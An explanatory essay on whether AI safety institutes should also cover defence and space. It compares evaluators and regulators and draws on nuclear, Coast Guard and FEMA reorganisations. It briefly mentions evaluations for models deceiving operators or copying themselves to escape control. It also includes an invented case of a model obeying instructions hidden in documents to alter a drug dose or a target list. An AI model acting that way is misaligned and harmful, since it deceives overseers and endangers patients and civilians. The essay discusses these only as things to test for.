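# Should AI safety bodies also cover defence and space, or keep to immediate public safety?

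## What AI safety bodies do, and what joining them to defence and space would mean

An AI safety body is a public organisation that tests artificial intelligence (AI) systems, advises on them or regulates them to prevent harm. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and a year later nine countries and the European Union belonged to an international network of such bodies. Most of these bodies concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Those models are dual-use, so a company can sell the same one to a hospital and to an army. Governments therefore have to decide a safety body's remit, meaning which risks, systems and users it covers. Some people want the remit to include military AI and the AI that runs satellites and spacecraft. Others want the body to keep to present dangers to the public and leave defence to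 somebody else.

### Evaluators and regulators

AI safety bodies differ most in their legal powers. Evaluators test AI systems and give non-binding advice, while regulators can order companies to act and punish those that refuse.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, often before release. Its founding paper, the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), listed four things to test: whether a model could help malicious people, for instance with cyberattacks or biological weapons; whether it could damage society, for instance through biased outputs or manipulation; whether its safeguards hold up under attack; and whether it shows signs that it might escape human control by deceiving its operators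 or copying itself. The tests have no pass mark, and the institute does not declare models safe or take responsibility for decisions to release them.

An AI safety body also relies on companies to give it access voluntarily. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) suggests that being part of government probably helps, because the government may legislate if companies refuse.

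In November 2026, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a regulator under which developers of frontier models would have to assess risks, strengthen their cybersecurity, admit outside evaluators and report incidents, according to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. The regulator could also penalise companies, according to Business Standard's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026). In the United States, the FRONTIER Act, a bill of July 2026, would have independent verifiers with a federal licence assess the very largest developers. The Attorney General could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Frontier Act section by section* (2026).

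Pressure for mandatory rules is growing. In a September 2026 letter to the US Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups complained that voluntary commitments go only as far as the companies allow. Taylor reported in *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) that AISI is "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation get louder.

The difference in powers between evaluators and regulators matters a good deal for defence. An evaluator can test a military system as soon as a ministry agrees to hand it over, but the ministry may go ahead with the system even if the result is alarming. A regulator needs a statute that gives it authority over another part of its own government. Fines, the usual penalty, work badly against an army because they only move public money from one department to another, though the regulator could still fine the army's supplier.

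### How the institutes arose

In April 2023 the British government announced a £100 million taskforce to study the most advanced AI models, and in November, the month of its international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, it made the taskforce a permanent institute. Until then, companies had usually briefed officials about the risks of their own models. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the companies at Bletchley committed to independent testing. The United States announced its own institute the same month, Japan followed in February 2024, and Singapore, Canada and the EU set up or adapted bodies of their own. This spread became known as the "Bletchley effect". Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* rated the institutes the most concrete result of the process. A second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced a plan to link them,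 and the network first met in San Francisco that November. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) lists its ten members. In their mission statement, they described themselves as "technical organisations" (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). In December 2025 the group dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

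### Shared rules and shared organisations

People who ask whether AI safety should cover defence may mean either of two things, which an invented example helps to distinguish. Suppose one company sells the same model to three customers. A hospital uses it to summarise patients' records. An army uses it to sift surveillance reports for possible targets. A satellite operator, which rents some of its capacity to the army, uses it to plan manoeuvres that avoid collisions. Suppose a tester then discovers that the model follows instructions hidden in the documents it reads. A doctored referral letter could change a drug dose in a summary, a planted message could put a family's house on a target list, and a forged tracking notice could send a satellite into the path of another.

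A government could give the company the same duty to test for this flaw, repair it and report it, whoever the customer is. That would merge the rules, but the government could still leave enforcement to a health regulator, a defence inspectorate and a space agency.

A merger of organisations means that the same agency, or the same chain of command, handles both civilian safety and defence work. A government can do this without changing the law, and can keep stricter standards for hospitals than for the army. It can also apply common rules to both through separate agencies. Much of the confusion in the debate comes from arguments for common rules that shift partway through to supporting a common agency.

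The European Union's AI Act has a military exclusion, which means it does not cover systems "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* examines this wording. In the example, the Act could protect the patient, but the people near the suspected target would have to rely on other law.

### From shared test results to a single agency

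Between full separation and full merger lie several arrangements, each of which ties civilian and military work more closely than the one before.

The loosest arrangement is to share test results. The institute that found the hidden-instruction flaw sends its report to the army and the satellite operator, who each decide how to respond. Staff stay with their current employers. The institute can share its findings more easily than the army can, because the army may classify whatever its own testers find.

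Seconded staff, who are on loan from another organisation, convey more than a report can. An army engineer who spends a year at the institute learns how it tests AI models and can explain how soldiers use them in practice, though not to colleagues without security clearance. Britain already uses these looser forms of cooperation. According to the government's *Letter AI Security Institute*, AISI's scientists work closely with the Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory to assess what advanced models can do in dual-use science.

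A joint task force has its own goal and budget, and usually its own deadline. Testers from the health service, the army and the space agency attack the model together and write one set of findings, but each still reports to a separate chief. They will probably disagree over publication. If the army's testers found the worst fault, the army will want a say in who is told about it.

A common statute changes the law itself, so the company owes the same tests and incident reports on all three sales, even if three authorities receive them. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a partial version of this for the United States. The civilian standards agency NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly write one scale of hazard levels, each with required safeguards. The United States already grades nuclear facilities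 and laboratories that handle dangerous germs in a similar way. The same scale would cover the hospital's model and the army's, but AI for high-risk military missions would also face further rules modelled on those for weapons, including independent testing before deployment.

The fullest merger is a single agency with one director and one budget, so the same person decides whether engineers spend the week on a hospital's problem or the army's. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would do something close to this for AI testing by giving it to the Department of Energy, which also looks after America's nuclear warheads. The department's findings would feed into standards and licensing, and if superintelligence seemed likely from those findings, the department would have to draw up options that include nationalisation, as Biometric Update reported in *Bill before Congress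 would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

### The case for a wide remit

No single author makes this whole case, so it has to be put together from the arguments of rights groups, defence analysts and critics of the AI industry, who would disagree on most other issues.

One argument for including defence is that an army that buys the same AI model as a hospital also gets its flaws. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* puts the Pentagon's spending on bringing commercial AI quickly into military and intelligence work at nearly $200 million in 2025. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, made a similar point in February 2025. She warned that frontier models have inherent cyber vulnerabilities that can't easily be patched and would threaten national security if the models were used in defence. A military version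 may have been trained differently and may run on a closed network, so a tester would need access to both versions to find out which faults they share.

In EDRi's *Potential loopholes in the AI Act could allow use of intrusive tech* (2023), the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law warned that leaving military and national security systems out of the new European rules would open "a huge regulatory gap". ARTICLE 19's *AI development for military national security must uphold rights* lists the groups that backed the center's proposals, including Access Now and AlgorithmWatch. They fear that a risky system could escape the rules once somebody labels it a security tool. The Atlantic Council's *Second order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* (2025) describes the opposite problem, that civil rules affect the military despite the exclusion. They shape the market from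 which armies buy, courts may read them in ways that bind the military, and costs rise. Since rights campaigners and a defence-minded think tank both find that the exclusion doesn't fully separate civil from military AI, it probably doesn't. That supports common rules, or at least rules drawn up with both uses in view, but has little bearing on who should enforce them.

The most emotionally powerful argument for covering defence is that AI can do its gravest harm there, and there were cases in 2026. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) describes a fully autonomous Russian drone that killed three Ukrainian civilians in July, reportedly the first documented civilian deaths in that war from a weapon with no human involvement. It also cites an American strike on a school in the Iran war. An algorithm reportedly picked the target, allegedly from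 out-of-date data, and the people who should have caught the error did not. Cole and Wilkinson want mandatory testing of military AI in Britain. A safety body that ignored such cases would be ignoring deaths that AI has already helped to cause. Still, no British or American institute could have tested the Russian drone, and the use of out-of-date data is as much a failure of procedure as of a model. Staff who specialise in testing language models may also have less to offer a military targeting team than the argument assumes.

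Experts are also scarce. In 2024 the American institute had around a dozen staff and $10 million, according to Araujo and colleagues, and the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology observed in 2023 that only a small number of private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems. Two separate government teams would compete for the same few people. Vacancies that stay open for months, or staff who leave one team for the other, would indicate how serious the problem is. Seconding staff from one team to the other might solve it more cheaply than merging the teams.

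Finally, testers need classified information to judge whether a model gives real help with a nerve agent, so the British founding paper reserved national security evaluations for governments. The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* (2025) went further, calling malicious use and loss of control "fundamentally national security issues" and suggesting that "security" might have been the better name from the start. The argument is sound as far as access goes. But AISI was to draw on defence expertise from its first day while being part of the science ministry, so a civilian body can have access to classified information without serving military users.

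### The case for a narrow remit

This case, too, comes from several hands, and some of its parts are inferences that none of the people named here has drawn.

The best-documented risk of adding tasks is dilution, in which a body can lose attention, staff or money for its first task. Theorists of agencies with several tasks have studied this danger at length. Araujo and colleagues held that the early institutes worked because they were small, full of experts and free of "catch-all" responsibility for AI. Brookings likewise thought that the Bletchley process would succeed only if it stayed focused on safety. Both were writing in 2024 about other additions, such as innovation policy or the running of ordinary government programmes. Testing a frontier model for an army is much closer to what the institutes already do, so the argument applies only in part. Comparing staff hours spent on the first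 task before and after a change of remit would be a way to check for dilution.

Secrecy may also spread to the body's other work. An engineer on a classified project cannot discuss it while working on unclassified ones, and a cautious employer would soon send every publication through security review, including the hospital findings. This is an inference from how classified work operates, and none of the critics quoted here argues it. The result would be fewer or less detailed published evaluations. The British founding paper includes a promise to share findings with the public and other countries where that was safe, so later publications can be compared against it.

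Some critics doubt that safety bodies can stay independent when they work on defence. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) accuses AI companies and some "AI safety" organisations of replacing established safety methods with vague ones, so that militaries can adopt AI faster and at lower safety thresholds. Khlaaf raised the same worry about AISI's work with the defence laboratory, saying that superficial checks might give these systems "a clean chit before they are ready". A ministry that wants to field a system soon has an interest in a favourable evaluation. But Khlaaf called for harder scrutiny of military models, by people insulated from industry partnerships, and an institute that declined to examine those models would not provide it.

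The effect on foreign cooperation is harder to judge. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on global guardrails against loss of control only if the United States and China take part, and The Strategist noted in 2025 that China had created a safety institute and signalled that it wanted to work with the Western ones. Beijing seems likely to share less with a body that also serves a rival's armed forces, and ordinary citizens may be slower to report harms to it, though neither publication draws these conclusions. Allies have not been deterred so far. Britain became coordinator of the international network in December 2025, ten months after it put "security" in its institute's name and tied the institute more closely to the Ministry of Defence. China is not a member of the network, so its reaction remains untested.

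The renaming of the institute in February 2025 drew complaints that it was neglecting present harms. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the UK Parliament that the new name better reflected the institute's essential remit, and his department confirmed that it would not focus on bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, said he was "deeply concerned" in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change "disappointing" in UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025). Yet the institute still covered fraud and child sexual abuse material, which are also present harms. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) objected instead to the neglect of accidents that have no culprit.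 It compared studying only misuse to ignoring the safety of an aeroplane and worrying only about who the pilot is. Its examples of systems that might malfunction included water management, electricity grids and battlefield systems, so on this view a body that looks only for attackers fails to protect both soldiers and civilians.

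## What happened when American safety agencies were split or merged: nuclear power and disaster relief

Britain and the United States set up their AI institutes only three years ago, so they are too new to show whether defence work would weaken a safety body's focus or independence. American nuclear and disaster agencies have a much longer record. In 1974 Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 2002 it moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Coast Guard into the new Department of Homeland Security, whose main purpose was to prevent terrorism. Much else changed in the same years, so the effects of either reorganisation are hard to isolate.

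### The break-up of the Atomic Energy Commission

After the Second World War, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran the plants that made America's nuclear weapons. A 1954 law let private companies own reactors and gave the commission two more jobs, to encourage the new industry and to keep it safe. The idea of separate agencies came up later in the 1950s, but Senator Clinton Anderson's staff advised against a split, mainly because it would be hard to recruit qualified people for an agency that only regulated. This account comes from a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which eventually took over the safety work. People who want AI testers kept together make much the same argument today about recruiting.

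The strain became clear when utilities rushed to order reactors in the late 1960s. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory caseload grew by about 600 percent, but its regulatory staff grew by only about 50 percent. The new reactors were also far larger than any that engineers had experience running, which created a problem that the commission handled badly.

A broken pipe could drain the water that cools a reactor's core. Radioactive decay keeps producing heat after shutdown, so the fuel might then melt. In 1967 an AEC task force concluded that molten fuel from a large reactor could get through the containment building, which engineers had until then treated as the last line of defence. Safety now depended on the emergency system that pumps fresh water into the core, but such systems had been tested very little. The AEC had been planning a test reactor in Idaho since the early 1960s. Weak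 management and a change of design hurt the project, but the commission also diverted money from it to the fast breeder reactor, which produces more fuel than it burns and which the AEC's chairman called a national priority. The AEC's regulatory staff and safety advisers complained, without success.

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests on a mock core nine inches long. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90 percent of it ran out through the break that had let out the original coolant. The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and withheld information about them even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. It then published interim safety rules before its own task force had finished studying the problem. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, called the rules "operationally vague and meaningless". The public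 hearings that followed took 135 days and exposed disagreements among the commission's own experts.

The mock core differed from a real one, which is 144 inches long, in many ways besides length, so the tests did not prove that the emergency systems would fail. The concealment is better evidence of a conflict of interest than the test results are. At the time, the AEC was asking President Nixon to back the breeder reactor, and bad news about safety could have reduced its support in Congress. Critics said that an agency promoting nuclear power could not be trusted to regulate it.

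The AEC's budget also favoured development over regulation. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) called the AEC's regulators "weak and undernourished". In 1969 the commission spent $9 million on regulating nuclear power and $230 million on developing civilian reactors. By 1974 regulation had $54 million, or 14 percent of the combined total, so the AEC was already correcting the imbalance before Congress acted. Even then, only 1,400 of its 7,439 employees worked for the regulatory division. That division owned one laboratory, worth $1.7 million, while the AEC as a whole had technical facilities worth $9.7 billion. The development side managed the regulators' safety research for them, mostly in its own buildings.

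Slow licensing gave the nuclear industry its own reason to want a split. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, Nixon asked Congress for an agency that could concentrate on licensing and presumably speed it up. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974. The NRC and the Energy Research and Development Administration opened in January 1975, and the latter became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

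### What the regulators gained

The split gave the regulators the final say. The AEC's commissioners also had to promote reactors, and they could overrule their safety staff. The NRC did not have that job, and its safety judgments were, in the fairly modest words of its history, "less susceptible to being overridden by developmental priorities".

The split also brought more money and staff, though most of the staff growth would probably have happened anyway. The Senate committee expected the new regulator to start with 1,923 staff, against 1,400 at the AEC in 1974, but the AEC had already requested 1,745 in its 1975 budget. The more important gain was an office of safety research with its own staff. The original bill would have left the regulators to rely on outside contractors or the development agency's staff, which the committee rejected as an incomplete separation. The committee estimated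 the net extra cost of setting up both agencies at about $4 million a year.

The committee found that an internal AEC study had judged the protection of bomb-usable material in private hands "entirely inadequate" against theft. One reason was that the AEC's regulatory division gave security less priority than reactor safety. The committee responded by giving security its own bureau, equal in rank to the one for reactor safety. An AI safety body that stays out of defence could still neglect one danger in favour of another.

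It is much harder to say whether the split made reactors safer. The worst accident at an American commercial reactor, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, happened under the NRC. Devanney, in *Conflict of interest yes please*, defends the AEC's double role, arguing that its plants produced some of the cheapest electricity ever and harmed no member of the public. That record is weaker evidence than it seems, since many of the plants ran for most of their lives under NRC rules. On Devanney's view, a regulator with no stake in the industry also has no reason to care whether anybody builds a reactor. This is a real drawback of separation, and politicians of both parties have tried to reduce it. Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, trace five decades of attempts to reform the NRC, up to a 2024 law and an executive order from President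 Trump. They find that the latest changes are making the agency more efficient, but warn that careless ones could undermine public confidence.

### The weapons plants that the split left out

Congress separated the regulation of civilian nuclear power from its promotion but changed almost nothing about how nuclear weapons plants were run. The plants went to the development agency, which was to run them "in much the same manner" as the AEC had. The Senate committee noted that the new regulator would have no licensing power over the agency's noncommercial nuclear work, and that an assistant administrator inside the agency would have to check its safety instead.

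*Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, a Library of Congress history (Offenhauer, 2009), traces the gap to before the split, to the 1954 law that required a licence for every commercial reactor but not for weapons plants. At first this made little difference, because safety reviews on both sides were informal and drew on the same committee of experts. But companies that might be refused a licence wanted to know the standard in advance, so the AEC wrote standards down, made them legally binding and hired people to enforce them. Licensing also gave the public a right to hearings. On the weapons side, AEC staff wrote safety orders into contracts, and contractors treated them as "'goals' to be met over time". The AEC depended on those contractors to meet its production targets and seldom punished them.

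For twenty years a single agency handled both civilian and military nuclear safety, but the two still diverged because the rules differed. This suggests that putting hospitals and the army under one AI safety body may not be enough to make the army meet the hospitals' standards.

The Energy Department went on supervising its own weapons plants until the late 1980s. Then the Chernobyl accident frightened the public, the arms race slowed, and news came out about pollution and hazards at the ageing sites. Congress argued mostly over how much power to give an outside overseer. Opponents of full regulation said delays in the name of safety would amount to "unilateral disarmament". In 1988 Congress settled on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, made up of five experts with a staff. The board can investigate, demand documents and hold hearings, but it cannot issue orders to the department.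 It sends recommendations to the energy secretary, who must reply but may refuse them. The secretary remains both "operator and regulator" of the plants, according to the board's *Our Mission and History*. Under the U.S. Code's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, the board must also consider whether its advice is feasible, and its remit excludes the safety of the weapons themselves.

The DNFSB's advice had some influence. Offenhauer reports that in the board's first twenty years, energy secretaries accepted every formal recommendation and drew up a plan to carry it out. However, the board commissioned that history, and a plan doesn't show that the problem was fixed. The board may also have asked for less because it knew it could be refused. Still, most advisory committees don't get all their recommendations accepted, and the secretaries' duty to answer in writing probably helped. The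 DNFSB later argued that Congress had been right to make it an adviser rather than a regulator, because outside regulation could delay weapons work.

The board also shows that a safety body can publish some of its findings about secret defence work. According to *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, the board's inspectors at five weapons sites write weekly reports, which the board publishes. The board also issued 20 letters about safety problems in the 2024 fiscal year. In one, it questioned a plan for a plutonium plant in South Carolina that assumed workers would notice a spill or a fire with their own senses and get out before they received any radiation. AISI and its counterparts could publish on defence systems in this way if a defence ministry agreed or a law required it.

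The board's weak point has been its membership. In 2018 outside reviewers found that quarrels among the members had damaged the agency's work and its staff's morale. The board needs three members for a quorum, and the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025) reported that it fell to two in January 2025, when its chair retired. Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025) reported that it fell to one that October. The Spokesman-Review reported that unless new members arrived, the board would lose its power to make formal recommendations by January 2026. Its roughly 110 staff could keep inspecting about 100 facilities, and Shetty (2025), in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*, found them still at work on a plutonium plant at Los Alamos. But the letters that the energy secretary must by law answer come from the board, not its staff.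 A president who dislikes such an overseer can therefore leave its seats empty, with much the same effect as abolishing it.

### The Coast Guard after September 11

The Homeland Security Act of 2002 instead merged 22 agencies into one department. Two of them did safety work that had little to do with terrorism: the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which organises help after disasters, and the Coast Guard, which rescues sailors, inspects ships, polices fishing and cleans up oil spills. According to Cuéllar's *Hidden Environmental and Regulatory Implications of Homeland Security*, some members of Congress from both parties tried to keep the Coast Guard out of the department to protect its environmental and safety work. They failed, but the Act required the department to keep the Coast Guard's older missions intact and the department's inspector general to review them every year,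 so there are unusually good figures on those missions.

GAO's *Coast Guard* (2004) compared the service before the September 2001 attacks with the service in fiscal year 2003. Its operating budget had grown by 32 percent after inflation and its staff by 9 percent. Its ships, boats and aircraft were used for 741,000 hours, up from 534,000. Hours spent on port and coastal security rose from about 19,000 to nearly 255,000. This was more than the increase in total hours, so the hours spent on all other tasks combined fell. The table shows the changes in hours for those other tasks alongside the Coast Guard's own measures of results.

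| Task | Change in hours | Result in 2001 | Result in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence readiness | +518% | units combat-ready 67% of the time | 78% |
| Stopping illegal migrants | +81% | 82.5% intercepted | 85.3% |
| Icebreaking and iceberg patrol | +44% | 7 days of closed waterways | 7 days |
| Buoys and other aids to navigation | −2% | 1,677 collisions and groundings | 1,523 |
| Keeping out foreign fishing boats | −16% | 219 incursions detected | 153 |
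| Search and rescue | −22% | 84.2% of people in distress saved | 87.7% |
| Domestic fishing rules | −26% | 98.6% of fishermen in compliance | 97.1% |
| Stopping drug smugglers | −44% | 11.7% of cocaine seized | not yet known |

On hours alone, this looks like dilution, because most of the older tasks lost time at sea even though funding rose. The war in Iraq added to the pressure. The Coast Guard sent 11 ships, 24 boats and 1,195 people to the Persian Gulf, although its budget had assumed they would be doing other work. According to Defense Daily's *IG*, the inspector general's review for 2009 found that the service had spent more time on security than on its other missions for the eighth year running, and that the gap had widened from 10 to 12 percent.

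The results are more reassuring, at least for rescue. Coast Guard officials gave three reasons why fewer rescue hours had not led to more deaths: fewer people called for help, boating classes and inspections may have prevented some emergencies, and boats on security patrol were sometimes already close to an accident. If the last reason is right, security patrols helped with rescue. GAO was cautious because the Coast Guard had little data to support any of these explanations.

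Some of the other measures can improve when the Coast Guard does less. For example, the number of foreign fishing boats detected depends on how many patrols are looking for them, so a fall in patrols can look like a fall in illegal fishing. The boat and aircraft hours also leave out most of the work on ship safety and marine pollution, which largely doesn't need boats or aircraft. As a result, the best audit of dilution in an American safety agency covers almost none of the agency's regulatory work. That work is the closest the Coast Guard comes to what an AI safety body would do, and Cuéllar thought that new missions and shifting budgets were putting it under pressure.

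The Coast Guard's shift toward security began before it joined the new department on March 1, 2003, five months into the fiscal year. GAO's *Coast Guard* (2002) had found security taking "center stage" the previous November. Less than two weeks after the move, Hecker (2003), in *Coast Guard*, told Congress that work on fisheries and drugs had dropped sharply after the terrorist attacks and stayed low, while rescue was close to its historical level. (GAO's later figure for rescue is lower, perhaps because it covers a different period.) The attacks therefore caused the shift, and the Coast Guard would probably have sent its ships to the ports whichever department it belonged to. The merger may have helped make the change permanent, but these figures cannot separate its effect from that of the threat.

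### FEMA and Hurricane Katrina

Supporters of narrow remits more often cite FEMA. *The Disaster after 9/11* (Perrow, 2006) describes it as a small agency that President Carter assembled from several others. Its director answered to the president until 2003, when FEMA joined the Department of Homeland Security. There it came under a secretary and lost grant programmes for disaster preparedness to another office. The Mercatus Center, which favours free markets, complained that the move added layers of bureaucracy with overlapping oversight.

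Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast in August 2005 and killed more than a thousand people. House and Senate inquiries found that FEMA had too few trained staff and could not get supplies to the people who needed them. The Senate inquiry linked part of the failure to the reorganisation, which had moved preparedness grants out of FEMA and so weakened its ties with the state and local officials it had to work through in a disaster. But the inquiries also blamed inexperienced leaders, the state of Louisiana, the city of New Orleans and the White House. The levees failed because of flaws in their design and construction. FEMA had also been slow and disorganised after Hurricane Andrew in 1992, when it was still independent.

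The Coast Guard, which was in the same department as FEMA and answered to the same secretary, rescued or evacuated more than 33,000 people after Katrina and earned praise in the inquiries. It had entered the merger with its own command and boats, and with a law protecting its missions, while FEMA had no comparable protection.

Congress seems to have drawn the same conclusion. The Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of 2006 left FEMA in the department but gave it back most of its preparedness work. It required an administrator with emergency experience who could advise the president directly, and it barred the secretary from substantially cutting FEMA's functions without a new law. The Coast Guard already had similar protection. The Act suggests that a safety agency inside a security department needs legal protection for its main task, preferably enacted before the merger rather than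 after a disaster.

### Did the president want the older tasks to shrink?

In *Crisis Bureaucracy* (2006), Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast argued that President Bush, who had first opposed creating the Department of Homeland Security, changed his mind to avoid a defeat in Congress. They argued that he then backed a very large department partly because it would serve domestic aims unrelated to terrorism. Agencies given security duties but no extra money would have to take people and funds from their older work, some of which was regulation that the administration did not much like. The three found a similar wish for control behind earlier reorganisations, including Carter's creation of the Department of Energy.

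The Coast Guard only partly fits this argument. Several of its older tasks did lose hours, as the argument predicts, but its budget rose by almost a third in two years, so it had more money for the new work. Icebreaking gained hours, and rescue results did not get worse. The shift had also begun more than a year before Congress passed the Act. None of this disproves the claim about Bush's motives, since a president may want a change that has already begun. The argument may work better for inspections and rule-making, which boat hours don't measure. It also gives a reason to look at who proposes a merger, since a minister who finds AI testing inconvenient could weaken it by moving it into a defence department, without having to argue against it.

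### Why a new task crowds out an old one

Dilution can also happen when nobody wants it. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed why in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model a worker divides effort between two tasks, in amounts t1 and t2. The employer cannot see the effort, only a noisy measure of each result, and pays a reward of a1 per unit on the first measure and a2 on the second. The effort costs the worker C(t1, t2), in time and fatigue. A worker who puts some effort into both tasks will add to each until the last unit costs as much as it earns:

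a1 = ∂C/∂t1 and a2 = ∂C/∂t2

Much then depends on how the tasks interact. If both draw on the same hours, work on one makes work on the other more costly, and a bigger reward for the first pulls effort away from the second. Suppose the employer cannot measure the second task at all, so that a2 is zero. The best reward for the first is then

a1 = (B1 − B2 × C12/C22) ÷ (1 + r × s² × (C11 − C12²/C22))

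B1 and B2 are what one more unit of effort on each task is worth to the employer. C11 and C22 measure how quickly the marginal cost of each task rises, and C12 measures how strongly the two tasks compete. The worker's dislike of risk is r, and s² is the noise in the measure. Because of the subtraction in the first bracket, the employer should reward the measured task less, and perhaps not at all, when the unmeasured task is valuable and competes strongly with it, even if the measure is perfect.

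To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose the director of a safety body can put effort into tests for the public, p, and tests for the army, d. The director weighs the rewards against a burden of ½p² + ½d² + ½pd, where the last term represents competition over the same staff. With only the public task, and a reward of 6 per unit in budget and praise, the director chooses p = 6. Then the army offers a reward of 9 per unit. The conditions become p + ½d = 6 and d + ½p = 9, so p = 2 and d = 8. Total work rises from 6 units to 10, but work for the public falls by two-thirds. Raising the public reward to 9 as well would bring p back to 6.

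The result is very different if the two kinds of work help each other. If the testers can reuse the army's software on civilian models, the last term of the cost becomes −½pd, and with the original rewards of 6 and 9, p rises to 14. Whether defence work would dilute an AI safety body therefore depends a good deal on how many of its tests can be used for both civilian and defence work.

The model fits the AEC well, because a finished reactor is easier to see than an accident that never happened. According to the NRC's history, officials wanted "tangible signs of progress" and found it easier to assume that somebody would solve the safety questions than that somebody would build the reactors. The model partly fits the Coast Guard too. Rescue had a published target of saving 85 percent of people in distress, and its results held up. Domestic fishing enforcement lost a quarter of its hours and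 finished at 97.1 percent compliance against a target of 97. That may be chance, but it is also what one would expect if managers cut a task until it only just met its target. The model accounts less well for professional pride, which probably protected sea rescue as much as any target did.

Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer should give easily measured tasks to one worker and the others to somebody else, so that strong rewards for the measured tasks don't harm the rest. Applied to agencies, this is an argument for separation. It also suggests a cheaper remedy, publishing hours and results for the public task so that cuts become visible.

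### What the statistics say about agencies with several purposes

Nuclear power and disaster relief are only two cases, too few to settle the question. Carrigan (2018), in *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, studied a broad set of American federal agencies and found that those with more programmes performed worse. This supports the narrow remit, but it is a correlation. Congress may give extra programmes to agencies whose work is already difficult, and a count of programmes does not distinguish closely related tasks from unrelated ones.

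Carrigan has also questioned the usual remedy more directly than any other scholar. *Structured to Fail* (Carrigan, 2017) examines the habit of blaming mixed missions for regulatory disasters such as the Gulf oil spill of 2010 and the Fukushima meltdown of 2011. According to a Cato Institute review, its case studies include the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling, and Japan's nuclear safety agency, which, like the AEC, belonged to a system that promoted the industry it policed. After each disaster, politicians reorganised the regulators to sharpen their focus. Carrigan challenges the diagnosis behind these reorganisations and attributes such agencies' performance to a mixture of daily operations, internal organisation, politics and outside events. If politicians want more drilling and less inspection, a separate inspectorate will face that pressure too.

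In *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), the legal scholar Eric Biber examined the multitask problem in public agencies and argued that they tend to neglect goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with their main one. Splitting an agency turns an internal conflict into one between agencies, which somebody still has to resolve. Biber saw some promise in letting one agency monitor or advise another, which is roughly how the nuclear safety board works with the Energy Department.

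Separation also cuts regulators off from the people who know the technology best. The Senate committee recognized this problem in 1974. It gave the new nuclear regulator a right to the development agency's information and laboratories, and extended licensing to some of that agency's demonstration reactors, so that the regulator's staff would learn about new designs before companies tried to sell them.

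## The United States: frontier model testing moves towards the National Security Agency

The United States first tried to give civilian testers access to defence expertise without putting them under a defence agency. The US AI Safety Institute was part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, and worked with military and intelligence specialists through a joint task force. In June 2026 President Trump gave the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) the power to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to need special treatment. The NSA, part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the civilian testers to stop publishing their reviews of AI models.

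### A civilian institute with defence partners

The institute founded the task force, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), in November 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members came from the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks; and the National Institutes of Health. They would lend experts and equipment, devise tests together and attack models to see what an enemy could do with them. Their subjects included nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and "conventional military capabilities". By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

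The institute chaired TRAINS, so a civilian body kept the lead. The task force's only military question was whether a commercial model could help somebody build a weapon or fight a war. Its announced tasks did not include checking whether the Pentagon's own AI was safe to use.

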